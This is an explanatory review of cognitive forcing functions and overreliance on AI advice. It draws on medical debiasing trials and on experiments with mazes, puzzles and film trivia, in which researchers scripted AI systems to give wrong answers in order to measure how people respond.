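# Cognitive Forcing Functions in AI-Assisted Decision Making

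## What cognitive forcing is and the problem it addresses

A cognitive forcing function is a design, applied at the moment of decision, that requires or strongly prompts people to reason about a case or the advice they have on it. In AI-assisted decision making, the advice comes from software and may be a suggested diagnosis, a draft contract or a chatbot's answer. People can accept, change or reject this advice, but they often accept it when it is wrong. Designers use forcing functions to make that less likely, for instance by hiding the advice until the person asks for it or requiring a written reason before the decision goes through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs (deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis) to catch their own mistakes.

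Suppose a viewer of the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams* is asked what pet Asenath has and faintly remembers the right answer, a cat. The viewer asks an AI tool to make sure, reads that Asenath keeps a female capuchin monkey, and writes down "monkey", but would have answered correctly without the tool.

The viewer is hypothetical, but the reply about the monkey came from a real language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) recorded it for an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They showed it, along with other replies that were nearly all wrong, to people answering six questions about visual details in films. When no money depended on the answers, people who could consult the AI got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Everyone could write "I don't know", but people with AI access did so far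 less often. They answered more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have kept some people from giving correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these percentages measure how people treat wrong advice, not how often AI gives it. Three stronger models they tried (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often answered the same questions correctly, including the one about the cat, but all three failed the one about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy.

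### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | AI's error avoided |

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions. Researchers who study older kinds of automation call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology.

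Both words refer to what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance from trust on this basis. A programmer who doubts a code assistant but accepts its insecure code to meet a deadline has overrelied on it. In a case the paper cites, lawyers overrelied on a language model when they filed a court brief without knowing that the model had invented six of the citations in it.

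The table simplifies in two ways. Rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer, since a person choosing among ten options can avoid the AI's mistake and make a different one. The table also omits what the person would have decided alone. A viewer who had no idea about Asenath's pet and wrote "monkey" overrelied as much as the viewer who remembered the cat, but only the second viewer would have been right without the AI. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record each person's answer before showing the advice.

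Experiments should count underreliance as well as overreliance, because a fall in overreliance alone doesn't show that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI system gives right advice in 75 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. A person who accepts everything makes 25 errors, all of them overreliance. If a change to the interface makes this person reject 40% of the advice regardless of its quality, overreliance falls from 25 cases to 15. But the person now also rejects 30 pieces of right advice, so their score drops from 75 to 55. A good forcing function would improve reliance discrimination, the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

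Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but a person can also follow wrong advice for other reasons, such as having no time to check it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

The clearest medical measurement comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced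 readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each drop reflects help from the right suggestions, so the drops overstate how much the wrong ones reduced the accuracy readers would have had on their own.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on another mammography study, in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye measurements showed that the radiologists also looked at those cases less. This suggests that at least part of the problem is how much people examine the case, which designers may be able to change.

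### Wrong answers from language models

Unlike a suggested rating on a screen, a chatbot can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Participants first answered, on their own, 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one experiment, the researchers then took the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had a language model argue for the wrong answer in a conversation of up to five minutes. After the conversation, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% when the assistant only displayed a one-line message that the wrong answer was correct.

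A later experiment in the same series tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of American adults, who learned the correct answer after every question. On the last question, when GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer to people who had started out right, it persuaded 63% of them.

These models were told to persuade and allowed to lie, so the test was harsher than an ordinary chat in which the assistant errs by accident. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, whose accuracy they controlled through hidden prompts. Compared with the accuracy of people who had no chatbot, these people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

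Stronger models released since these experiments give wrong answers less often, so people have fewer chances to over-rely on them. But a lower error rate doesn't show how people respond when a model is wrong, which these experiments measured by setting the errors in advance.

### From machine guards to interfaces

In engineering, a forcing function is a constraint that blocks an action until some condition holds. A factory machine with an interlocked guard will not start while the guard is open. A car's gearbox can lock out reverse while the car is moving forward. In *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman sorts forcing functions into interlocks, which enforce the proper order of operations; lock-ins, which prevent people from stopping an operation too early; and lockouts, which keep people away from a dangerous place or action.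 Forcing functions need careful use because people find them annoying and try to get around them, according to College of Wooster's *CS320 DOET CH4* (2025), lecture slides on Norman's chapter.

A cognitive forcing function uses the same mechanism as the safety switch on a factory machine, but it can only encourage thinking, not guarantee it. The machine's switch detects whether the guard is closed, and a closed guard keeps fingers away from the blade. An interface can't detect reasoning in this way. It can detect only that a person has clicked, that thirty seconds have passed, or that a box contains some text. The designer hopes that a person who clicks, waits or types will also think, but people can click immediately, look at their phones for thirty seconds, or type "looks fine".

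In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had to submit a written reason with their final answer, and the instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. Many still gave up a correct answer that they had been nearly certain of. Strong overreliance can therefore occur even when people must give a reason. The experiments cannot show whether the requirement reduced overreliance even slightly, because every participant had to give a reason.

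Meeting the condition also guarantees less with a cognitive forcing function than with an interlock. Once the guard is closed, the injury that the interlock exists to prevent can no longer happen, but a person who has written a reason can still accept wrong advice. In most applications the interface cannot prevent this because it cannot detect that the advice is wrong. If it could, it could correct the advice. Finding out whether a cognitive forcing function works therefore takes experiments, whereas an engineer can often tell whether an interlock works by inspecting it.

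The designs differ mainly in what the person must do. The least demanding design hides the advice until the person clicks to see it. A waiting design holds back the advice, or the button that confirms the decision, for a set time. A writing design requires the person to write something, such as their own answer before the advice appears, a reason for their final choice, or a reply to a question about the advice. A checking design gives the person a list of things to verify in the AI's work before approving it, such as whether every source in a draft exists. A product can apply any of these designs to every case, or only to cases that some signal marks as risky.

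### The usual experiment

In most tests of these designs, participants work through a series of cases with known answers and get advice on each. The advice often comes from a simulated AI, which the researchers script so that they control how often and where it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that gave correct advice on 75% of them. Researchers assign interfaces to participants at random, so that a difference between groups reflects the interface rather than the sort of person who would choose it.

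Studies usually compare cognitive forcing with an explanation baseline, an interface that shows the AI's recommendation and an explanation at the same time and requires nothing further from the user. This baseline makes sense because many designers had expected explanations alone to let people spot the AI's errors. Researchers compare how often each group follows wrong advice, rejects correct advice, and makes the right final decision. Some experiments add a group without AI to measure how well people do on their own.

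Scripting the advice lets researchers include enough wrong answers to measure overreliance. A system that is right 98% of the time would give each participant an average of only half a wrong answer over 25 cases. But when a quarter of the advice is wrong, people have many more chances to notice an error and grow suspicious than they would with a good system at work, so the size of an effect in the laboratory may not carry over. The choice of participants is also a concern. Raees and Papangelis found that 7 of their 22 experiments used a simulated AI and that 20 relied on lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with what the participants knew. Someone earning a few dollars for judging pictures of meals has less reason than a doctor to check the advice, and less knowledge to check it with.

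In 20 of the 22 experiments in the same review, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice and could then revise it. Researchers mostly ask for a first answer so they can tell whether the advice overturned a correct judgement or confirmed a mistaken one. But requiring a first answer is itself a forcing design. If the comparison group also has to give one, it has already done some of the thinking that the design under test should provoke. The experiment may therefore understate what forcing would achieve in an ordinary product, where the advice is on the screen from the start.

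## Forcing strategies in medical diagnosis before AI

Doctors sometimes settled too quickly on a wrong diagnosis long before software suggested diagnoses to them. An emergency physician often sees a patient for a few minutes, recognises a pattern and names a disease, usually correctly. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, studied the cases where the pattern misleads. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that doctors can prevent many of them. He proposed that physicians learn in advance where diagnosis tends to go wrong and attach a deliberate check to those situations.

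Croskerry described universal, generic and specific forcing strategies. A universal strategy is general knowledge of how reasoning fails, which a doctor can apply to any patient. A generic strategy guards against one kind of error across many diseases. For example, a doctor can make a habit of looking for a second fracture after finding one on a hand X-ray. A specific strategy guards against one well-known diagnostic error. The University of Maryland School of Medicine, in a summary of Croskerry's paper, gives the example of mistaking a head injury for drunkenness. A doctor could guard against this by examining every apparently drunk patient for signs of head injury.

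### Training in advance and tools at the moment of decision

Croskerry's strategies depend on the doctor remembering to use them, since no external check stops a doctor who forgets. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) write in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* that the doctor has to know the common biases, detect one in their own thinking, decide to intervene, and apply a remedy that works. Detection is especially hard because people are mostly unaware of their biases while deciding.

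Tools used at the moment of decision, such as diagnostic time-outs, don't require the doctor to notice a problem first. A checklist gives the doctor questions or possible diagnoses to consider, and some procedures make the doctor rule out an alternative before continuing. A hospital can require these steps for every patient, including those whose diagnosis seems obvious.

Hartigan and colleagues describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. This looks like cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, and a busy doctor may stop there and prescribe antibiotics. Doctors call this premature closure, which means ending the search once one diagnosis seems to fit. But suppose the patient has had recent surgery, has hardly moved since, and takes oral contraceptives. These facts raise the likelihood of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can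 travel to the lungs and kill.

A doctor trained in Croskerry's method might remember to consider a blood clot on seeing a hot, red leg, but a doctor who feels sure the leg is infected may never recall that rule. A time-out just before the prescription would make the doctor stop, though the doctor could spend it reviewing the same red skin and reach the same conclusion. A checklist of causes of leg pain would explicitly list blood clots. Having to rule out a clot would demand the most of the doctor, who would need to ask about recent surgery and read the medication list.

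All of these checks also depend on the user's knowledge. A student who has never learned that contraceptives raise the risk of clots could read the medication list repeatedly and see nothing wrong.

### Trials of training

Medical schools began teaching forcing strategies with almost no evidence that they reduced errors. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) ran the first sizeable controlled trial, reported in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. They recruited final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada during four-week emergency medicine placements. Students in the first eight placements attended a 90-minute seminar, and those in the next three had the same time for private study.

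The seminar covered search satisficing, which means stopping after the first finding, and availability bias, which in these cases meant choosing a common disease that comes easily to mind over a rarer one that fits better. Students learned to watch for each bias and practised on cases with feedback. More than three weeks later, 145 trained and 46 untrained students diagnosed six test cases in a compulsory exam. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger joint alongside a broken hand bone. Two had only one diagnosis, to catch students who searched too much, and in the last two the correct diagnosis was uncommon.

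| | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| **Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one** | 52% | 48% |
| **Named a second diagnosis when there was none** | 64% | 77% |
| **Found the uncommon correct diagnosis** | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The middle row suggests why more searching might not have helped. Students in both groups readily named second diagnoses that did not exist, so they were willing to look further but couldn't tell a real finding from an imagined one. Someone who doubts all AI advice equally has the same problem, as the arithmetic of underreliance showed.

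The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random, and with only 46 controls they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. The effect of a single seminar may also fade within three weeks, although an earlier pilot by the same group had found no effect even immediately after teaching. The researchers also suggest that students may be the wrong people to train. Students have seen too few patients to diagnose by quick recognition, so warning them against it may help little, and experienced doctors might gain more.

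Other evidence on training is thin and mixed. BestBETs, a service that publishes short evidence reviews for emergency medicine, searched 615 papers and found only two relevant studies of teaching doctors or students to counter their biases, one of them Sherbino's trial. Hartigan and colleagues describe a more successful randomised trial by Jenkins, in which mental health professionals learned about the errors that affect diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children and then made fewer errors on written cases built around them. Training may work better when it concerns one condition that the learner already treats, but a single trial can't establish that. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (Bagley, 2026) recommends case-based teaching about biases for veterinary students but doesn't report a trial of it.

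### Trials of tools used during diagnosis

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a tool much closer to the interfaces that AI researchers later built. They gave doctors and medical students ten short medical cases online, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case before they could move on. Its steps, based on the acronym SLOW, were to ask whether they were sure, look at the data for what was lacking and how it linked together, and consider the opposite and the worst case.

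People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, and people without it got 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more, so a benefit of even half a case in ten looks unlikely for the people analysed. But O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned for about 168 participants and could analyse only 76 of the 300 they recruited, because most of the others gave up after a case or two or typed nonsense.

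The SLOW checklist did not clearly slow participants down. The checklist group took 1,472 seconds on average and the control group 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants clicked through the checklist. If so, the trial can't measure the effect of using it carefully.

The same researchers also interviewed 20 doctors and students who talked through the cases aloud, most of them using SLOW. They liked the tool, and some reframed a case or made a safer plan for the patient. Talking aloud to an interviewer may itself have made them think harder. In *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, users of a different checklist also expected it to be useful in clinical work. The SLOW trial gives reason not to treat such approval as evidence of better diagnosis.

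Structured reflection has a better record. Doctors write down a first diagnosis, list the findings for and against it, name alternatives, consider the evidence for each possibility, and then rank them. Silvia Mamede and colleagues tested this method on 36 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) using eight cases, some of which resembled diseases the residents had recently seen. The resemblance made misdiagnosis more likely, and structured reflection corrected some of the errors. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in 38 residents who had read about a misleadingly similar disease earlier in the day.

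In an earlier experiment with 42 residents, Mamede's group found no overall benefit from reflection, only an improvement on complex cases. Most of these experiments compared reflection with instructions to diagnose quickly or give the first diagnosis that came to mind. That comparison may overstate the benefit of reflection, since doctors in a clinic can take longer to think. Hartigan and colleagues add that extra time could explain some of the gains in this research.

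Extra time alone doesn't seem to improve diagnostic accuracy, however. Norman and colleagues asked 204 residents to diagnose 20 cases, telling about half to be quick and the rest to be thorough. The thorough group took longer but was no more accurate. Unlike an instruction to be careful, reflection gives doctors a sequence of steps to follow.

### The 2016 review

In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (2016), Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of ways to improve diagnostic reasoning. The table shows the general pattern.

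| Method | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching about reasoning or bias** | 6 | Better scores on questionnaires about thinking and bias in three; little or no gain on cases in the other three |
| **Checklists** | 4 | Mixed |
| **Cognitive forcing strategies** | 3 | Mixed |
| **Guided reflection** | 5 | Some benefit in all five |
| **Instructions to reason in a certain way** | 7 | No significant difference in five |
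| **Other methods** | 3 | Mixed |

Lambe and colleagues concluded that guided reflection was the most consistently successful method. Four of the five studies of guided reflection came from overlapping research teams, so independent replication would make the finding much stronger. Lambe and colleagues also state in their abstract that cognitive forcing strategies improved accuracy and confidence judgements. That claim is based on three studies with 114 participants in total. One of the three, in which residents were asked to argue for alternative diagnoses of skin diseases, found no significant benefit.

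Two of the checklist experiments help explain why results varied so much. Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students either a list of possible diagnoses or a general checklist against bias. Only the list of diagnoses made students more accurate than their first impressions. Sibbald and colleagues had residents examine a heart and lung simulator and then verify their diagnosis with a checklist. The checklist helped only those who could re-examine the simulator. In both experiments, people improved when they had something new to consider, either a disease they had overlooked or findings from a second examination.

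A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), pooled 29 studies of tools that doctors could use at work. Without the three studies that had included training with the tool, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), enough for the average person using a tool to do better than about 58% of people without one. No type of tool or user showed a significantly larger benefit.

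### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education at McMaster and a co-author of Sherbino's trial, thinks the debiasing movement misjudged the cause of most errors. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), he and several colleagues accept that experimenters can induce biases, particularly availability bias, but argue that nobody has established how much biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They attribute many errors to missing or badly organised knowledge. They say that teaching doctors to recognise biases has not reduced errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has brought small but consistent benefits.

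If Norman is right, slowing down can't fix many errors, because a doctor who doesn't know a disease won't discover it by pausing. Sherbino and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which doctors taking a Canadian licensing exam were more accurate on the diagnoses they made faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people answer quickly when they know the answer and slowly when they are struggling. The same pattern would appear even if extra thought helped everyone. The experiment with 204 residents is more convincing because the researchers told them how fast to work.

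Supporters of debiasing reply that doctors often have the knowledge and fail to use it. Croskerry (2013) still called debiasing essential to sound clinical reasoning, and discussed forcing functions as an important way to achieve it. O'Sullivan and Schofield say they wrote their cases to require no advanced knowledge. They found no difference in error rates between junior and senior participants, though with so few participants they could have missed one. Almost all participants (98.6%) failed the case about base rates (how common a condition is). That could reflect bias, but it could also mean that few doctors had learned the calculation.

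The best evidence for the debiasing side comes from the reflection experiments, several of which Mamede led. Residents who had just seen a similar disease made errors, then corrected some of them on reflection without any new information. They must therefore already have had the knowledge to get those cases right. But the researchers arranged the misleading exposure, so the experiments can't show how often this happens on a ward.

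Either explanation can apply to the patient with the red leg. One doctor knows that contraceptives raise the risk of clots but never looks at the medication list, an error that a required check could prevent. Another reads the list but doesn't know about the risk, and needs a colleague, a reference book or a checklist that includes it. Whether forcing is worth the extra effort therefore depends on how many errors are of the first kind, which the trials do not show.

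### What AI researchers took from medicine

Buçinca and colleagues took from this literature the distinction between educating people in advance and intervening when they decide. They used the name "cognitive forcing" for the second approach, although Croskerry had used it for strategies that doctors learn beforehand. They also wrote that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and faulty synthesis of information rather than missing knowledge. They cite Graber's 2012 review, *Cognitive interventions to reduce diagnostic error*, which starts from the observation that errors in clinical reasoning occur in most missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses. Norman could accept that observation and still dispute how many of the reasoning errors come from bias.

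Buçinca and colleagues also state that forcing functions at the time of decision improve diagnostic accuracy more than educational strategies do, citing Sherbino's trial and Lambe's review. Sherbino's trial compared training with no training and included no tool at the moment of decision, so it can show only that one kind of training failed. None of the 28 studies in Lambe's review compared bias training with such a tool either. Guided reflection had more success than teaching in the review, but that comparison is between separate studies with different participants and measures of success.

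One experiment in the review comes closer to a direct test. Arzy and colleagues gave 51 senior doctors ten cases, most of them containing a misleading detail. Warning the doctors about misleading details did not make them more accurate, but having them pick out the most influential detail, set it aside and diagnose the case again reduced errors. This favours a concrete task over a warning, although the warning came just before the cases and was much briefer than a course of training.

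Trials beyond Buçinca's two citations have mixed results. The SLOW checklist, used at the moment of decision, brought no benefit, while Jenkins's training, given in advance, reduced errors. The 2022 meta-analysis, published after Buçinca's paper, supports a small benefit from tools but did not compare them with training. Overall, tools that set a specific task have a somewhat better record than one-off lessons about bias. The trials do not establish that timing is the reason, since simple instructions to think harder are also given at the moment of decision and mostly fail.

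AI advice also changes the task. Doctors in these trials were checking their own first idea, mostly with knowledge they already had. A person using an AI system is checking the system's answer, and the explanation may contain facts the person lacks. Making people read a correct explanation could therefore give them some of the knowledge they lack, which a pause can't do.

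## Why people accept wrong AI advice

A forcing function can work only if it addresses the reason people accept wrong advice. Some people don't know enough to judge the advice. But people also accept errors they could have caught, and researchers have two main accounts of why. The dual-process account attributes overreliance to fast, automatic thinking, which a designer has to interrupt. The other account holds that people accept advice unchecked when they expect checking to take more effort than it's worth.

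### Following a general rule about the AI

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, a division Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. On this dual-process account, people who work with an AI system soon form a general rule about its competence, such as "it's usually right", and apply it automatically to each new recommendation. They could examine the recommendation, but nothing prompts them to. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment, for instance, saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and may have stopped looking closely by then.

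Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, possibly because users don't examine them closely. A faulty explanation can expose an error only to someone who examines it, and may just make the AI look competent to anyone else. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says users tend to process explanations through System 1, which gives them an illusion of understanding. The article also describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

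If the dual-process account is right, an interruption should reduce overreliance even when it adds no information and doesn't make the advice easier to check, because the person can already catch the error and only needs a prompt to look for it. Buçinca and colleagues designed their forcing functions on this basis.

### Weighing errors against effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that people don't always accept what software suggests. For example, few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the value of getting it right, though not necessarily consciously.

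Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this choice mathematically. In simplified notation, let *a* be the probability that the AI's advice is right, and *h* the probability that the person will be right after working on the case. Let *s* be the stake, meaning how much better off the person is with a right decision than a wrong one, and *e* the cost of the effort. Working on the case raises the chance of a right decision by *h* − *a*, so it is worthwhile when

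(*h* − *a*) × *s* > *e*

Holstein and colleagues wrote the inequality for a person who either accepts the advice or solves the case alone. It also applies to a person who checks the advice, if *h* is their accuracy after checking and *e* is the effort of checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats solving alone, accepting advice unchecked and verifying it as separate options, each with its own drawbacks.

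Suppose a shop owner uses software that reads the totals on suppliers' invoices and gets 90% of them right. Comparing each total with the original invoice would raise her accuracy to 98%. Each mistake costs her $20 to sort out later, and each comparison takes effort that she values at $2. Checking saves her (0.98 − 0.90) × $20 = $1.60 per invoice, which is less than $2, so she accepts every total without checking. Over 100 invoices she accepts all ten wrong totals, an overreliance rate of 100%, even though checking them all would have taken effort she values at $200 and saved her only $160.

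She would start checking if the software cut the effort to 50 cents by marking where on the invoice it had found each total. She would also start if each mistake cost $40, because checking would then gain her $3.20. But if the software's accuracy rose to 97%, checking would gain her only 20 cents, and she would skip it even at the lower effort. Better AI can therefore reduce errors while making people less likely to catch those that remain.

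The inequality describes a sensible choice only if the person's estimates are right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a formal model of the time people spend checking AI output, shows that workers check less when they believe the AI's error rate is lower, and that below some rate they should stop checking altogether, so a worwho trusts the AI too much stops too soon. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, so their estimates of the effort saved may also be wrong.

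People may accept wrong AI advice when checking it takes effort and the errors mostly harm other people. An employee who approves invoices for someone else, or an official who decides benefit claims, can skip checks that would be worthwhile for everyone affected, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having people solve mazes. Participants had to decide which of four possible exits could be reached from the start. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall,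 so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake.

The five studies included 731 different people, some of whose results the researchers used in more than one study.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Maze size, and whether people saw a drawn path** | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| **Path drawn on the maze or written out as a list of turns** | 340 (170 new) | Less overreliance with the drawn path in medium and hard mazes |
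| **How obvious the AI's mistake was in hard mazes** | 286 (31 new) | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| **Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct hard maze** | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| **Choice between higher pay without an explanation and lower pay with one** | 76 | People gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for drawn paths than for written ones |

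The results for maze size fit the effort-cost account. People can solve an easy maze quickly, so a drawn path saves little effort. Solving a hard maze takes a long search, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is much quicker. The drawn path reduced overreliance only where it made checking much easier than solving the maze. Written paths did no better than no explanation at any maze size, presumably because tracing a long list of turns through a maze is also hard work.

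Vasconcelos and colleagues think many explanations in earlier studies failed to stop people from accepting wrong AI advice because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task without them. In Buçinca's task with pictures of meals, for example, checking an explanation meant estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up.

The blue paths are weaker evidence for the cost-benefit account. Only 15 people saw them, and a change of colour attracts attention without people weighing costs, so the dual-process account would also predict less overreliance. People also gave up little pay for explanations. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for a written one, a difference worth less than two cents.

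Mazes also suit the effort-cost account unusually well because a drawn path shows everything a person needs to verify the exit. A chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis, by contrast, can read well but omit the fact that would expose the error. The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results by never telling participants how accurate the AI was, giving no feedback during the main task and not describing the AI in human terms. Ordinary chatbots have reputations and talk like people, so trust may matter more outside the laboratory.

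### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, think saving effort is only part of the explanation. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they do with a calculator. In their view, people treat a chatbot's fluent, confident answer as authoritative and don't feel the doubt that would normally make them think harder.

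Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3", a third kind of thinking that happens outside the brain. Their theory extends the dual-process account and keeps its central idea, that people accept wrong answers because nothing prompts them to think deliberately. They also acknowledge that accepting an AI's answer without scrutiny can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person.

Participants solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. When the researchers' hidden prompts made the chatbot err, it gave the obvious but wrong answer with a short justification.

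In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They also reported more confidence than people without a chatbot (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, which probably overstates how often people surrendered, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. Someone who worked through a puzzle, got the obvious but wrong answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

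The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Both accounts suggest that a time limit should increase reliance on the chatbot, because it makes thinking more demanding and leaves less time to deliberate. But people with the limit consulted the chatbot about as often as people without it, and followed a similar share of its wrong answers (72.3% versus 74.6%). Typing a question to the chatbot also takes time, which may have hidden an effect.

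In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

| | Without incentives and feedback | With incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers from the chatbot that people rejected** | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| **Right answers from the chatbot that people followed** | 87.6% | 92.2% |
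| **Regular users' accuracy when the chatbot was right** | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| **Regular users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong** | 26.8% | 40.6% |

People rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so they became better at telling right advice from wrong. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw. Among regular users, who consulted the chatbot on at least two puzzles, the gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice shrank only from about 50 percentage points to 44, partly because they also did better when the chatbot was right.

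Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Payment raises the stake in the inequality, while feedback shows people how often the chatbot is wrong.

The remaining gap is compatible with the idea that people accept wrong advice to save effort, because the payment was small. With incentives and feedback, people without a chatbot got 64.2% of puzzles right. Always copying the chatbot would have given the right answer about half the time. Solving a puzzle alone therefore earned about three cents more on average than copying, plus a better chance in the lottery. Some participants may reasonably have decided that this wasn't worth the trouble.

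### Money without feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback in their experiments on film questions. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In one experiment, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question. People who could consult the AI did so on 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Payment made no significant difference to the accuracy of people without AI, who could only search their memories, so the improvement probably came from relying less on the AI.

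But 16% was well below the 27% that paid people achieved without AI. Effort alone can't easily explain this, because someone who remembers a detail from a film can write it down without asking anyone. The people who gave up correct answers must have thought the AI knew better. In another experiment, when money was at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI. According to the inequality, someone this sure of the advice has little to gain from checking it, even when errors are expensive.

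That belief resembles the general rule in the dual-process account, so both accounts can be partly right. People may form an impression of an AI system quickly and with little thought, then use that impression to decide whether checking the system's advice is worth the effort.

### Interrupting people or changing the costs

The dual-process account suggests interrupting users so that they start to think. The effort-cost account suggests making answers easier to check, for example by linking each claim to the passage that supports it, or giving users more to lose when they accept a wrong one.

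If a shop owner has to wait 30 seconds before approving an invoice, she loses that time whether or not she checks the invoice. The wait makes checking more worthwhile only if she can check during those seconds, because checking then takes less extra time. On the dual-process account, the wait could also help by breaking her habit of approving everything.

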